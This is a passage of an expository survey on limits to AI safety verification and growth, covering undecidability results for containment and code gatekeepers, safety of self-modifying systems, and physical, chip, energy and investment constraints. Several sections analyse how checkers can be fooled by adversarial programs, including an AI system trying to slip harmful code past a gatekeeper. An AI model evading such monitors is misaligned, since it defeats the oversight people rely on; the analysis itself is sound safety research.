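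Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Suppose that a program D could. Someone could then write a program G that runs D on G's own code, then loops forever if D predicts that G will stop, and stops if D predicts that G will run forever. D would be wrong about G either way, so D cannot exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

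Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. For example, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever print the letter X. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length, which a computer can measure.

No checker can tell safe programs from unsafe ones in every case, even if "safe" only means never performing one forbidden act, such as unlocking a bank vault. For any computation M that does not itself unlock the vault, we can write a program that runs M and then unlocks it. This program is safe exactly when M never stops, so a checker that worked in every case would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

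*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program, only a few lines long, that checks whether each even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes and performs the forbidden act if it finds one that is not. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is such a sum, so the program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. No counterexample exists below 4 × 10¹⁸, but Pérez-Acle treats the conjecture as open, and nobody can certify the program as safe until someone proves the conjecture.

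He ran it for a million steps, and it checked every even number up to 2,000,004 without doing anything forbidden. A similar program, built on the false claim that every square is below one million, performed the forbidden act at step 1,001. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would prove the first program safe, but a universal checker would also have to settle every other conjecture that somebody could write into a program this way.

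### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) give the best-known application to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They imagine a control program that reads an AI system's code and its input, which may be as complex as the state of the world, and lets the system run if and only if it will not harm humans. They use the construction above, with an act that harms humans in place of the vault, to prove that no such control program exists. To apply the result to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent system could run any program and has at least one harmful operation available.

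Their definition of containment requires a control program to block harmful runs and allow harmless ones. A program that blocked everything would prevent all harm but fail this test. They treat such total isolation separately and object that it would forfeit the benefits of the AI. Their theorem therefore rules out a program that perfectly separates harmful runs from harmless ones, but not one that sometimes blocks harmless runs too.

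They also apply Rice's theorem to intelligence itself and conclude that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived. Again, the theorem rules out only a test that works on every program. People can still recognize a particular program's abilities without such a test, as they did with Deep Blue's ability to play chess.

Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that engineers care about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, researchers in formal verification, the field that proves mathematically that code meets a specification, have proved that an operating system was correctly implemented.

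Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a superintelligence restricted that tightly could not help with epidemics or poverty. CSER answers that those problems are not arbitrary either, so a system could solve them without running arbitrary programs. People could likewise carry out any program with pencil and paper, but they have reasons for choosing which calculations to do.

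CSER is right about the logic. But since 2021, AI systems have moved closer to what Alfonseca and colleagues assumed, because AI agents now routinely write and run their own code in general-purpose programming languages. Developers could still build systems without this ability, but they have found it too useful to give up.

An example in the containment paper also shows that particular cases of a problem can be solved even when no algorithm can solve every case. A busy beaver is a very simple abstract machine that writes the maximum number of symbols possible for a machine of its size before stopping. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, the best known machine with five internal states wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other candidates remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved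 all of them and confirmed the record with a computer-checked proof.

### What a gatekeeper can confirm

Pérez-Acle studies the situation that coding agents create, in which an AI assistant submits programs and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each one may run. Every verdict requires a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

Certificates can prove that a program is unsafe. The certificate gives the step at which the program unlocks the vault, and the gatekeeper checks it by running the program for that many steps. But no system of certificates covers every safe program without also passing some unsafe ones. If one did, the gatekeeper could search for both kinds of certificate at once and would eventually find one for any program, which would again solve the halting problem.

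Some other rules are harder still, because no finite record of what a program did can prove either compliance or a violation. Suppose every customer must eventually get an answer. A program that has answered a million customers may ignore the next one, and a customer who has waited ten years may get an answer tomorrow. The same problem applies to the rule that a program's published output must not depend on a secret. Pérez-Acle proves that certificates can cover all the programs in a category exactly when a finite record of each program's visible behavior is enough to show that it belongs there. He advises people who write rules for AI to require visible acts where they can, such as publishing a signed statement before doing anything else.

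Every correct certification method also fails to certify some safe program not much longer than the method itself. This program searches for a certificate from the method that the program is safe, and unlocks the vault if it finds one. If the method certified the program, the program would unlock the vault and the method would be wrong. A correct method therefore never certifies it, so the search never ends and the vault stays locked. Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of four simple certifiers, and none certified the program built for it.

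A time limit makes the question decidable. If every program must stop after T steps, the gatekeeper can run each one for T steps in a sealed environment and see whether it unlocks the vault. But the gatekeeper cannot find a shortcut that is always right. An opponent can write a program that runs the gatekeeper's checker on its own code, unlocks the vault if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act on the verdict within T steps, the verdict is wrong. An always-correct checker must therefore use roughly T steps on some programs, up to the overhead of running one program inside another.

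To demonstrate this, Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against opponents written specifically for them, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the whole run was right every time. The other seven, including one that simulated half the run and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, were wrong every time.

Undecidability is relevant to real computers for the same reason, even though they are finite. A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, so in principle a checker can wait until the machine either breaks the rule or repeats a state. But a machine with only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

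Such opponents seem rare among programs not designed to be difficult. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs of 24 instructions, a test that covered the first 8 steps missed 30.2%, and one that covered 32 steps missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. He concludes that the hard cases are adversarial, not typical.

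Random instructions are a poor guide to the code that a capable AI system would write, and he acknowledges that another mix of programs would give other rates. An AI system trying to get something harmful past the gatekeeper would also be the kind of adversary that the theorems describe. The better reason for optimism is that the gatekeeper can refuse any program it cannot certify, so an adversary gains nothing by submitting one whose safety is undecidable. Linux already treats eBPF extensions to its core this way, admitting only those that its verifier can prove safe.

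The drawback is that the gatekeeper rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small test language. Methods that don't rely on guessing settled 98.2% of them for the forbidden-act rule, with no errors. For the rule about secrets, they settled only 42.6% of the programs whose true status he could establish. Crude rules also reject a larger share of safe systems as systems grow. In a separate test on simple finite models, banning every model that contained the forbidden act anywhere admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

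### Systems that rewrite themselves and systems built to stop

A safety proof for one version of an AI system may not apply to the next. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. It proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the successor will have the same safety status. The proof assumes that the rule depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and that the rule changes the safety status of some programs but not others. Keeping the same status is then a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies.

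Gumbau Mezquita draws the stronger conclusion that a safety certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing its behaviour, and that such a system is no longer general. His own example shows that this doesn't follow. In the example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the update rule replaces each program with one that answers no input except possibly 0. No successor is safe, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe also knows that the next one won't be. The undecidability comes entirely from the difficulty of judging the current version.

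Other rules make the future undecidable. Suppose each successor runs the old program and then unlocks the vault. The old program may contain no instruction for the vault, so it is clearly safe, but its successor is safe only if the old program never stops, which no algorithm can determine for every program. A system can also keep changing forever and stay safe. If its hundredth version prints 100 and stops, the next prints 101 and stops, and so on, no version ever touches the vault.

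The theorem therefore rules out a general method for predicting the effect of every possible self-modification. A developer can avoid this limit by letting a system make only changes that provably preserve safety. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this, but says the restriction would reduce the system's capacity for self-improvement. Nobody knows how large that reduction would be.

He also argues that a second AI system cannot supply the missing guarantee, because a supervisor able to judge a general system would have to be general too, and so would need its own supervisor. He overlooks the possibility that the system proposing a change could supply the proof. Checking a proof line by line takes very little ability, even when finding it takes a great deal, so the checker can be a small program that people have verified once and never change.

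In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI system and propose building only systems that are certain to stop. An ordinary neural network already has this property, because it computes its output with a fixed number of operations such as addition and multiplication. Suppose there is a "judge", a program that approves or rejects any output for a given input. If inputs are L bits long, somebody could in principle run the network on all 2ᴸ of them and check whether the judge approves every output.

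The question is then decidable, but nobody could check every input in practice, since a message of 40 characters at 8 bits each has 2³²⁰, or about 10⁹⁶, possible forms. Cleverer methods avoid this, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a 2017 proof that checking even simple properties of a common kind of network is NP-hard. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. The judge examines each output as the network produces it, and if it rejects one, the system gives a harmless approved answer instead, so every answer the system gives satisfies the judge.

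Melo and colleagues note that a system that always stops is not necessarily aligned, and that the same method could produce a provably misaligned system. An AI agent also runs its network in a loop, which can break the guarantee unless something, such as a step counter, forces the loop to end. They call writing the judge the main practical difficulty. A judge that examines one output at a time could also approve a series of steps that look harmless but together do harm.

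Gumbau Mezquita replies that although an algorithm can check a single finite system, none can certify a property across all finite systems, as the mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. This is true, but Melo and colleagues propose only to assemble particular systems from parts and operations already proved sound. The reply matters only for a system that is allowed to turn itself into any finite machine, and a developer who wants a guarantee has good reason not to allow that.

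### Whether alignment is unsolvable

These results all rule out a single procedure that correctly judges every possible system. They do not prevent developers from designing a particular system so that it can be proved safe, or from running only programs that come with certificates.

Developers can also settle for statistical assurance. Suppose a system handles three million independent, randomly chosen cases without a failure. If it failed once in a million cases on average, the chance of such a clean record would be

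(1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the developers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is lower than that. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves say that an arbitrarily small error rate remains possible in the best case. But the assurance covers only cases like the ones in the test. Gumbau Mezquita shows how to construct, for any finite set of tests, a system that passes them all and fails elsewhere.

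A system can be provably safe in one respect even if it is unpredictable in most others. For example, a program might be able to carry out any computation but have no instruction that unlocks a vault. Nobody can predict in general what it will compute, but its list of instructions is enough to show that it will never unlock the vault. Some researchers nevertheless infer from the halting problem that alignment must fail. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues that the behaviour of sufficiently general AI agents is undecidable and that perfect alignment is therefore "mathematically unattainable".

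Turing's argument shows that for every checker there is some program that it misjudges or never judges. It doesn't show that every capable AI system is unsafe, or that nobody can prove any of them safe. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky making the related point that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design for a mind, so a single counterexample would refute it.

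Yampolskiy believes that nobody can fully control advanced AI, and the best case for that view does not depend on the faulty inference. He argues that if one failure could end humanity, a system that is merely safer is not safe enough. Großmann adds that even rare failures accumulate, since a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion. Provably safe systems are of little help if they are too restricted to compete, because an unprovable system built by someone else is still dangerous.

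Nobody has a formal definition of harm either. The forbidden act in the theorems is one specified operation, while a real AI system could do harm through ordinary messages and purchases. A proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI would combine a specification of safety with a mathematical model of the world and a verifier, but Großmann points out that its guarantees would be only as good as the specification and the model. On this view, only a universal checker could have made up for all these weaknesses, because people could have used it on any system, and the theorems show that no such checker can exist.

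This is a serious argument for expecting alignment to be hard. But most of its premises concern competition between developers, the size of the stakes and the difficulty of defining harm, and no theorem about programs establishes those premises. Großmann grants that people may solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions, and uses "not solvable" to mean that nobody can give general guarantees for open-ended use. Yampolskiy's claim that partial safety does not exist where extinction is possible is mistaken, because reducing the probability of extinction from 10% to 0.1% would matter a great deal, even though extinction itself either happens or doesn't. Even a perfect checker would not have eliminated the risk, since the specification it used could be wrong.

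In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) tries to derive the impossibility from explicit assumptions. Yao assumes that a system is safe only if it causes no catastrophe on any possible input, and that the error society tolerates shrinks towards zero as AI becomes more capable. Yao argues that checking a system against this standard is coNP-complete, which means that one bad input quickly proves a system unsafe, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that no such input exists. Like the other worst-case results, this does not rule out that some systems are easy to check, especially ones designed to be.

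Yao also argues that safe systems make up zero volume in the space of all possible systems, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. But whole numbers take up zero length on the number line, and they are easy to find. Zero volume means only that a random search would fail, and neither engineers nor training pick systems at random.

Yao also argues that developers use machine learning because they cannot list the rules they want a system to follow, yet they need such a list to produce enough training examples. By that reasoning, no network could learn to recognise cats, since nobody can list the rules for that either. Yao could answer that mistakes are acceptable in a cat recogniser but not in a superintelligence. The argument would then depend entirely on the demand for near-zero error, which is a judgement about acceptable risk, not a mathematical result.

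### Conflicting preferences and hidden values

Two other families of results concern what an AI system should aim for. The first consists of theorems, like Arrow's, about merging individual rankings. Großmann cites a 2018 paper in which Peter Eckersley uses such theorems to argue that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement, and a 2024 paper in which Ge and colleagues show that standard ways of turning many people's preferences into a training signal can violate basic conditions of consistency. These results rule out a perfect merger of everybody's wishes, but an AI system can still follow one person's instructions or avoid acts that nearly everyone opposes. The second family concerns working out people's values from their behaviour, which no method can do without some assumption about how they make mistakes. For example, somebody who loses at chess may have wanted to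 win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well, and the moves alone fit both explanations. Such assumptions can come from psychology or from asking people what they want, though either source may be wrong.

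## Limits set by physics, chips and electricity

Theorems about programs hold however much computing power a machine has, but physics and industry limit the computing power itself. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information and a maximum speed for signals, and these limits apply to any technology, existing or future. Chip production, electricity supply and investment currently limit computing power much more tightly, but companies can increase all three.

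### The least energy that computing needs

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information costs energy. Take a memory cell that holds one bit, either 0 or 1, with equal probability. To erase it, a machine sets the cell to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy, which measures how many states a system might be in, has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At absolute temperature T, they do so by absorbing heat of at least

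E = kT ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

for each bit erased. A gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, is 10⁹ joules a second. A room-temperature computer that draws a gigawatt can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second.

Today's chips are far from this limit. In a rough research note from the organisation Forethought, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) say that chips can do about 10¹³ arithmetic operations per joule. They guess that an ideal chip would erase about ten bits per operation, because combining two 8-bit numbers into one loses eight bits and intermediate steps lose a few more. Each operation would then need at least 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, and today's chips use about 3.5 million times that amount.

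Whole data centres are less energy-efficient than single chips. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimates that the New Carlisle data centre in Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. An H100 does at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so the site can do at most about 1.3 × 10¹² operations per joule. A computer at Landauer's limit would do 27 million times as many. The largest training run of known size, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A one-gigawatt computer at Landauer's limit could do the same number in 14 milliseconds.

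No real machine will reach Landauer's minimum. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) notes that a computer could do so only by staying in equilibrium at every moment, so any computation that finishes in a finite time uses more energy, usually by many factors of ten. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) treats the energy needed to switch transistors as a more realistic minimum, since every switch charges and discharges a small part of the circuit. According to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), the logic gates in today's best chips typically use 10⁵ times Landauer's minimum. That figure is consistent with the estimate for whole operations if each operation takes a few hundred gates.

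Researchers who want to replace today's chip technology are aiming for energy use far above the ideal chip's minimum. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) sets a target of roughly 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). The low end of that range is about 35,000 times the minimum.

Landauer's bound rules out a room-temperature, one-gigawatt computer that erases 10³⁰ bits a second. It does not rule out any particular mental ability, because nobody knows the minimum number of erasures an ability requires, and the human brain runs on about 20 watts.

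### Reversible computing and more distant limits

Landauer's bound applies only to steps that destroy information. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, so the gate loses information. Another gate keeps the first bit and replaces the second with 1 if the two bits differed and 0 if they matched. This gate loses no information, because applying it twice restores the original pair. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* notes that the minimum energy required is zero for a step that preserves information.

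Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine could in principle carry out any computation reversibly. It keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, then runs backwards to return its memory to its original state without erasing anything. This takes extra memory and steps, and the machine still has to run slowly to waste little energy. Commercial AI chips don't work this way, but the possibility means that Landauer's bound rules out lower energy use only for machines that erase information.

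Cooling doesn't offer a similar way around the bound, at least on Earth. The bound is 100 times lower at 3 kelvin than at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator in a room at 300 kelvin needs 99 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at 3 kelvin, so the total energy is the same as at room temperature. Quantum computers need temperatures near 0.015 kelvin, where a refrigerator needs at least 20,000 joules of work for each joule of heat it removes. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* concludes from this kind of reasoning that they are "thermally futile" on Earth, but that doesn't follow, because a quantum computer's basic operations are reversible, and for some problems it needs far fewer of them than an ordinary computer does.

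The speed of light limits how closely distant parts of a machine can work together. Light travels 15 centimetres in the half nanosecond that a typical AI chip takes for one step, so chips at opposite ends of a data centre cannot share results at every step. A signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth along the surface, and about 100 milliseconds through glass fibre. Sending a message between Earth and Mars and getting a reply takes at least six minutes, so no AI system can coordinate machines on both planets from second to second.

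The speed of light does not rule out a single AI system spread over a region. The fastest nerve signals travel about 100 metres a second and take some 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. A signal in glass fibre travels 300 kilometres in that time.

Two other limits are too remote to affect any plan. Hans Bremermann argued that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. Jacob Bekenstein derived the maximum information that a region of a given size and energy can hold. For one kilogram inside a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres, that maximum is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. An AI model with a trillion 8-bit parameters, the numbers that training sets, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits. Energy would run out long before either limit mattered. Erasing bits at Bremermann's rate at room temperature would take about a thousand times the Sun's power output.

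### How much room is left

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in software, so a method that trains an equally good model with half the operations counts as doubling the hardware. Davidson and colleagues estimate how far effective compute could rise before it reaches physical limits, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

| Source of growth | Estimated room, in orders of magnitude | Basis |
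|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 (range 9 to 17) | Judgement about how much better than a brain a learning method could be |
| Chip technology of the present kind | 2 | An engineering estimate by Epoch AI |
| All irreversible chip technology | 6, including the 2 above | Landauer's bound, plus a guess at erasures per operation |
| Chip production powered from Earth | 5 | The supply of sunlight, plus a guess at AI's share of electricity |
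| Chip production powered by the whole Sun | 9 more | The Sun's output |

The software figure is the largest and depends least on physics. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, or 10¹⁵ a second for some 30 years. They assume that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10²⁹ operations, each as useful as one in a brain, which would make it five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person. They then add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives on focused study, and because evolution searches blindly and was limited to biological materials.

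Taken literally, the midpoint means that some future method could match that training run with 10¹⁶ operations, which one H100 chip can do in five seconds. No theorem rules this out, but it has no experimental support. The estimate is also sensitive to its starting point. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but the largest training run of known size is still about 200 times smaller than the one Davidson and colleagues assumed. If that smaller run already gives the abilities they expected from 10²⁹ operations, the gap between AI and human learning falls from five orders of magnitude to under three.

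A month after the research note, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) put the room for software improvement at about 12 orders of magnitude in its main text and 13 in its summary. These estimates differ by a factor of ten, and there is no physical reason to prefer either. According to the summary, 13 orders of magnitude would amount to about four improvements as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if capabilities keep rising with effective compute as they have recently.

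The estimate for chip technology has a firmer basis, because Landauer's bound follows from physics and the energy use of current chips can be measured. Its assumption of ten bit erasures per operation is a guess. If chips kept using a few hundred gates per operation and each gate erased a bit, the room for improvement would be about five orders of magnitude instead of six and a half. Reversible computing could raise it above either figure.

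For chip production, Davidson and colleagues suppose that AI's share of the world's electricity could grow a hundredfold, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%, and that solar power on Earth could multiply the economy's energy supply by 3,000. The world now uses energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts. Three thousand times that is a third of all the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere, so it is an upper limit rather than a construction plan. Part of the hundredfold growth in AI's share has already happened. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) estimates that AI used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, which leaves a factor of 20 to 60 before it reaches 10–30%.

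The estimates add up to 24 orders of magnitude of room for growth using energy from Earth, and 33 using all the Sun's energy. They rule out the endless growth that appears in simple models of an intelligence explosion, but they don't show whether AI research could reach those limits quickly. Better chips and more of them offer about 11 orders of magnitude on Earth. If AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold each year, it would use those up in about 28 years. Unless the estimates are wrong, growth at that pace cannot continue past the 2050s without reversible computing or energy from space.

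### A thousandfold rise in chip sales

For the next few years, chip factories will limit AI computing power much more than physics will. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), estimate that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, sees some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

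Suppose that a scenario needs quarterly sales to rise a thousandfold in three years. Three years contain four periods of nine months, so the trend gives

2⁴ = 16

A thousandfold rise in three years takes about ten doublings, or one about every three and a half months. Even the 2023 growth rate of sixfold a year, sustained for three years, would give only a 216-fold rise (6³ = 216). Anyone who proposes the scenario therefore has to explain what would make growth so much faster than the trend.

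Epoch AI also estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, which would mean a factor of 36 in three years. Quarterly sales and total capacity are different quantities, but a thousandfold rise is far above the trend in both.

More demand would probably not be enough to overcome the limit on chip production. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. Chipmakers already have a strong incentive to produce more, but new factories take years to build.

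Some bottlenecks can clear faster. In 2025 the main constraints on AI chips were advanced packaging, which assembles chips into a working unit, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds them. In one quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped, according to You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. It shipped about 65% more chips, and the chips were more powerful. For sales of computing power to rise a thousandfold in three years, the whole industry would have to double its shipments in ten of the twelve quarters.

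This exclusion covers total sales, and a single company's purchases could grow faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the industry's in 2025. If total sales of new AI chips grew 16-fold over three years, a company that went from buying a tenth of them to buying all of them would increase its purchases 160-fold.

A single training run could grow even more. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that final training runs took less than a quarter of research computing at each of three AI developers. Expanding the company's largest run from a quarter of its research computing to all of it would bring the factor to 640, and running it for twice as long would bring it to 1,280. No company is likely to do all this, but chip sales alone do not rule out a training run a thousand times larger than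 today's within three years. A run a million times larger would need nearly 800 times as much computing as the 1,280-fold run, so it remains ruled out unless the trend breaks.

Growth in raw computing power also understates growth in the work chips can do. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while computing power grew 2.6 times, because newer chips suit that work better. If those rates held for three years, capacity would grow about 97 times and computing power about 18 times. Software improvements would come on top of both, so a thousandfold rise in useful AI work would require much less growth beyond these trends than a thousandfold rise in chip sales.

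### Data centres, electricity and money

Epoch AI estimated the power capacity of Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, at 946 megawatts in the autumn of 2026. By early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first instead, at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average electricity demand of San Diego. These figures count the computing equipment without its cooling, and about 80% of them should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the two sites is uncertain.

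The power available at the largest AI data center has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, it would reach about 3.6 gigawatts by the second quarter of 2028. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by then, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 gigawatts. Either growth will slow, or someone will build a larger site that Epoch AI has not listed.

We can more confidently rule out a 20-gigawatt data centre by mid-2028, unless builders become much faster. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in a little under two years, so most sites that will open by then are already visible in satellite images. Epoch AI's data cover only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, so the largest site may not be listed. But a 20-gigawatt site would draw 25 times as much power as San Diego, and the largest power plant in the United States has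 a capacity of only about 7 gigawatts.

A single training run can use more power than one site can supply. Ostrovsky expects that frontier training could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade if trends continue, and that companies could supply this by connecting several data centres with fibre-optic cable.

AI-focused data centres worldwide used 155 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Our World in Data. A thousand times as much would be nearly five times all the electricity the world generates in a year. A thousandfold increase in AI computing therefore requires chips that do far more computing with each joule.

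Smaller increases are harder to exclude because the forecasts disagree. The International Energy Agency's main projection for AI-focused data centres in 2030 is 465 terawatt-hours, an average of 53 gigawatts worldwide. Ostrovsky calculates that AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 gigawatts by then if the trend continues. For comparison, all of American industry averaged 120 gigawatts in 2025. The agency's figure is an average and Ostrovsky's is closer to a peak, but that explains only part of the gap. Koomey and Masanet, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, complain that many recent assessments of AI's effects lack rigour. A future should be excluded for needing too much power only if it exceeds the highest credible forecast, since a low forecast would exclude futures that may well happen.

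Electricity is also easier to buy than chips. It costs little compared with the hardware, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford to power them, even at high prices. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days. Ostrovsky also notes that the American grid would have 76 gigawatts to spare if data centres could cut their annual consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down at times of peak demand. This is technically difficult, and he adds that operators would already do it if it were easy. Shortages are more serious locally, where they can stop a project without limiting how much can be built worldwide. Data centres use more than a quarter of the electricity in Virginia and more than a fifth in Ireland.

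Cost rules out the most extreme scenarios, such as a thousandfold rise in computing at anything like today's prices. Quartz reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital investments in 2025 and were likely to spend $600–700 billion in 2026. A thousand times either amount is several times the world's annual economic output.

If investment rose sixteenfold along with chip sales, those four companies would spend about $10 trillion a year by 2029, close to a tenth of world output. The nine-month doubling can continue until then only if computing keeps getting much cheaper, or if investors accept spending on a scale with few precedents. Epoch AI found that investment by five large cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would need to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep up the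 pace. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) examined Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's spending on computing had risen from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026. That is good evidence about the next year or so, but it doesn't show that investors would fund another sixteenfold increase.

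### Earlier warnings that chips or energy would stop progress

People have predicted before that hardware would soon hold AI back. In 2023 Constantin argued in *The Transistor Cliff* that transistors would stop shrinking around 2030, because heat would start to switch very small transistors on and off at random and manufacturers would reach the limits of etching circuits with light. That date has not yet arrived. As she pointed out, though, AI companies can also get more computing power from stacked circuits, specialised designs and larger numbers of chips. An end to shrinking would therefore not by itself end growth in computing power.

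She also described a more drastic scenario based on memory. Over 20 years, chips' peak computing speed had risen 90,000-fold, while the speed at which ordinary memory could supply them with data had risen only 30-fold. If that continued, and developers accepted at most a doubling of the time spent moving data, the computing power used for training could grow at most 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. GPT-5 might then arrive in 2040.

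OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Grok 4, released a month earlier, used about 25 times as much computing power as the usual estimate for GPT-4, already more than the scenario's limit for 2040. Constantin had offered the scenario as one possibility and listed ways around it, including stacked high-bandwidth memory and algorithms that fetch data less often, both of which developers used. The bottleneck she identified was real, since high-bandwidth memory was one of the main constraints on chip production in 2025, but her numerical limit depended on the technology staying the same.

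Pessimistic predictions about hardware have a long record of being wrong. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the computing power used to train the most notable AI models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, which multiplies to more than a billionfold in 15 years. This shows that companies have repeatedly found ways around particular obstacles, but not that they always will. Growth at that rate would take about 18 years to use up the 11 orders of magnitude that remain for hardware on Earth.

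A more recent warning, still unresolved, comes from *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, which announces a "6.5-year countdown" in its title and argues that more efficient hardware cannot offset the growth of AI computing indefinitely. Landauer's bound supports that argument for irreversible computers, but it doesn't support the short deadline. AI used about 18 gigawatts on average in 2025. If that doubled every year for six and a half years, it would reach about 1.6 terawatts, and the waste heat would equal roughly a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That much power would also be more than 40% of the electricity the world now generates, so a shortage of power stations would slow AI long before its heat could noticeably warm the planet.

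## Whether AI that improves AI must soon run into limits

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. His argument rules out any future in which AI takes over AI research but progress stays slow. Others argue that no explosion can happen, because ideas get harder to find or because researchers need computing power to test them. Physical limits do not settle the question, since they seem to leave room for enormous improvements in software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reject Good's inference in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and work out the conditions under which it would hold.

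### The growth condition

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given ability. Let R be the amount of research that goes into improving it. A standard model from the economics of growth is

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

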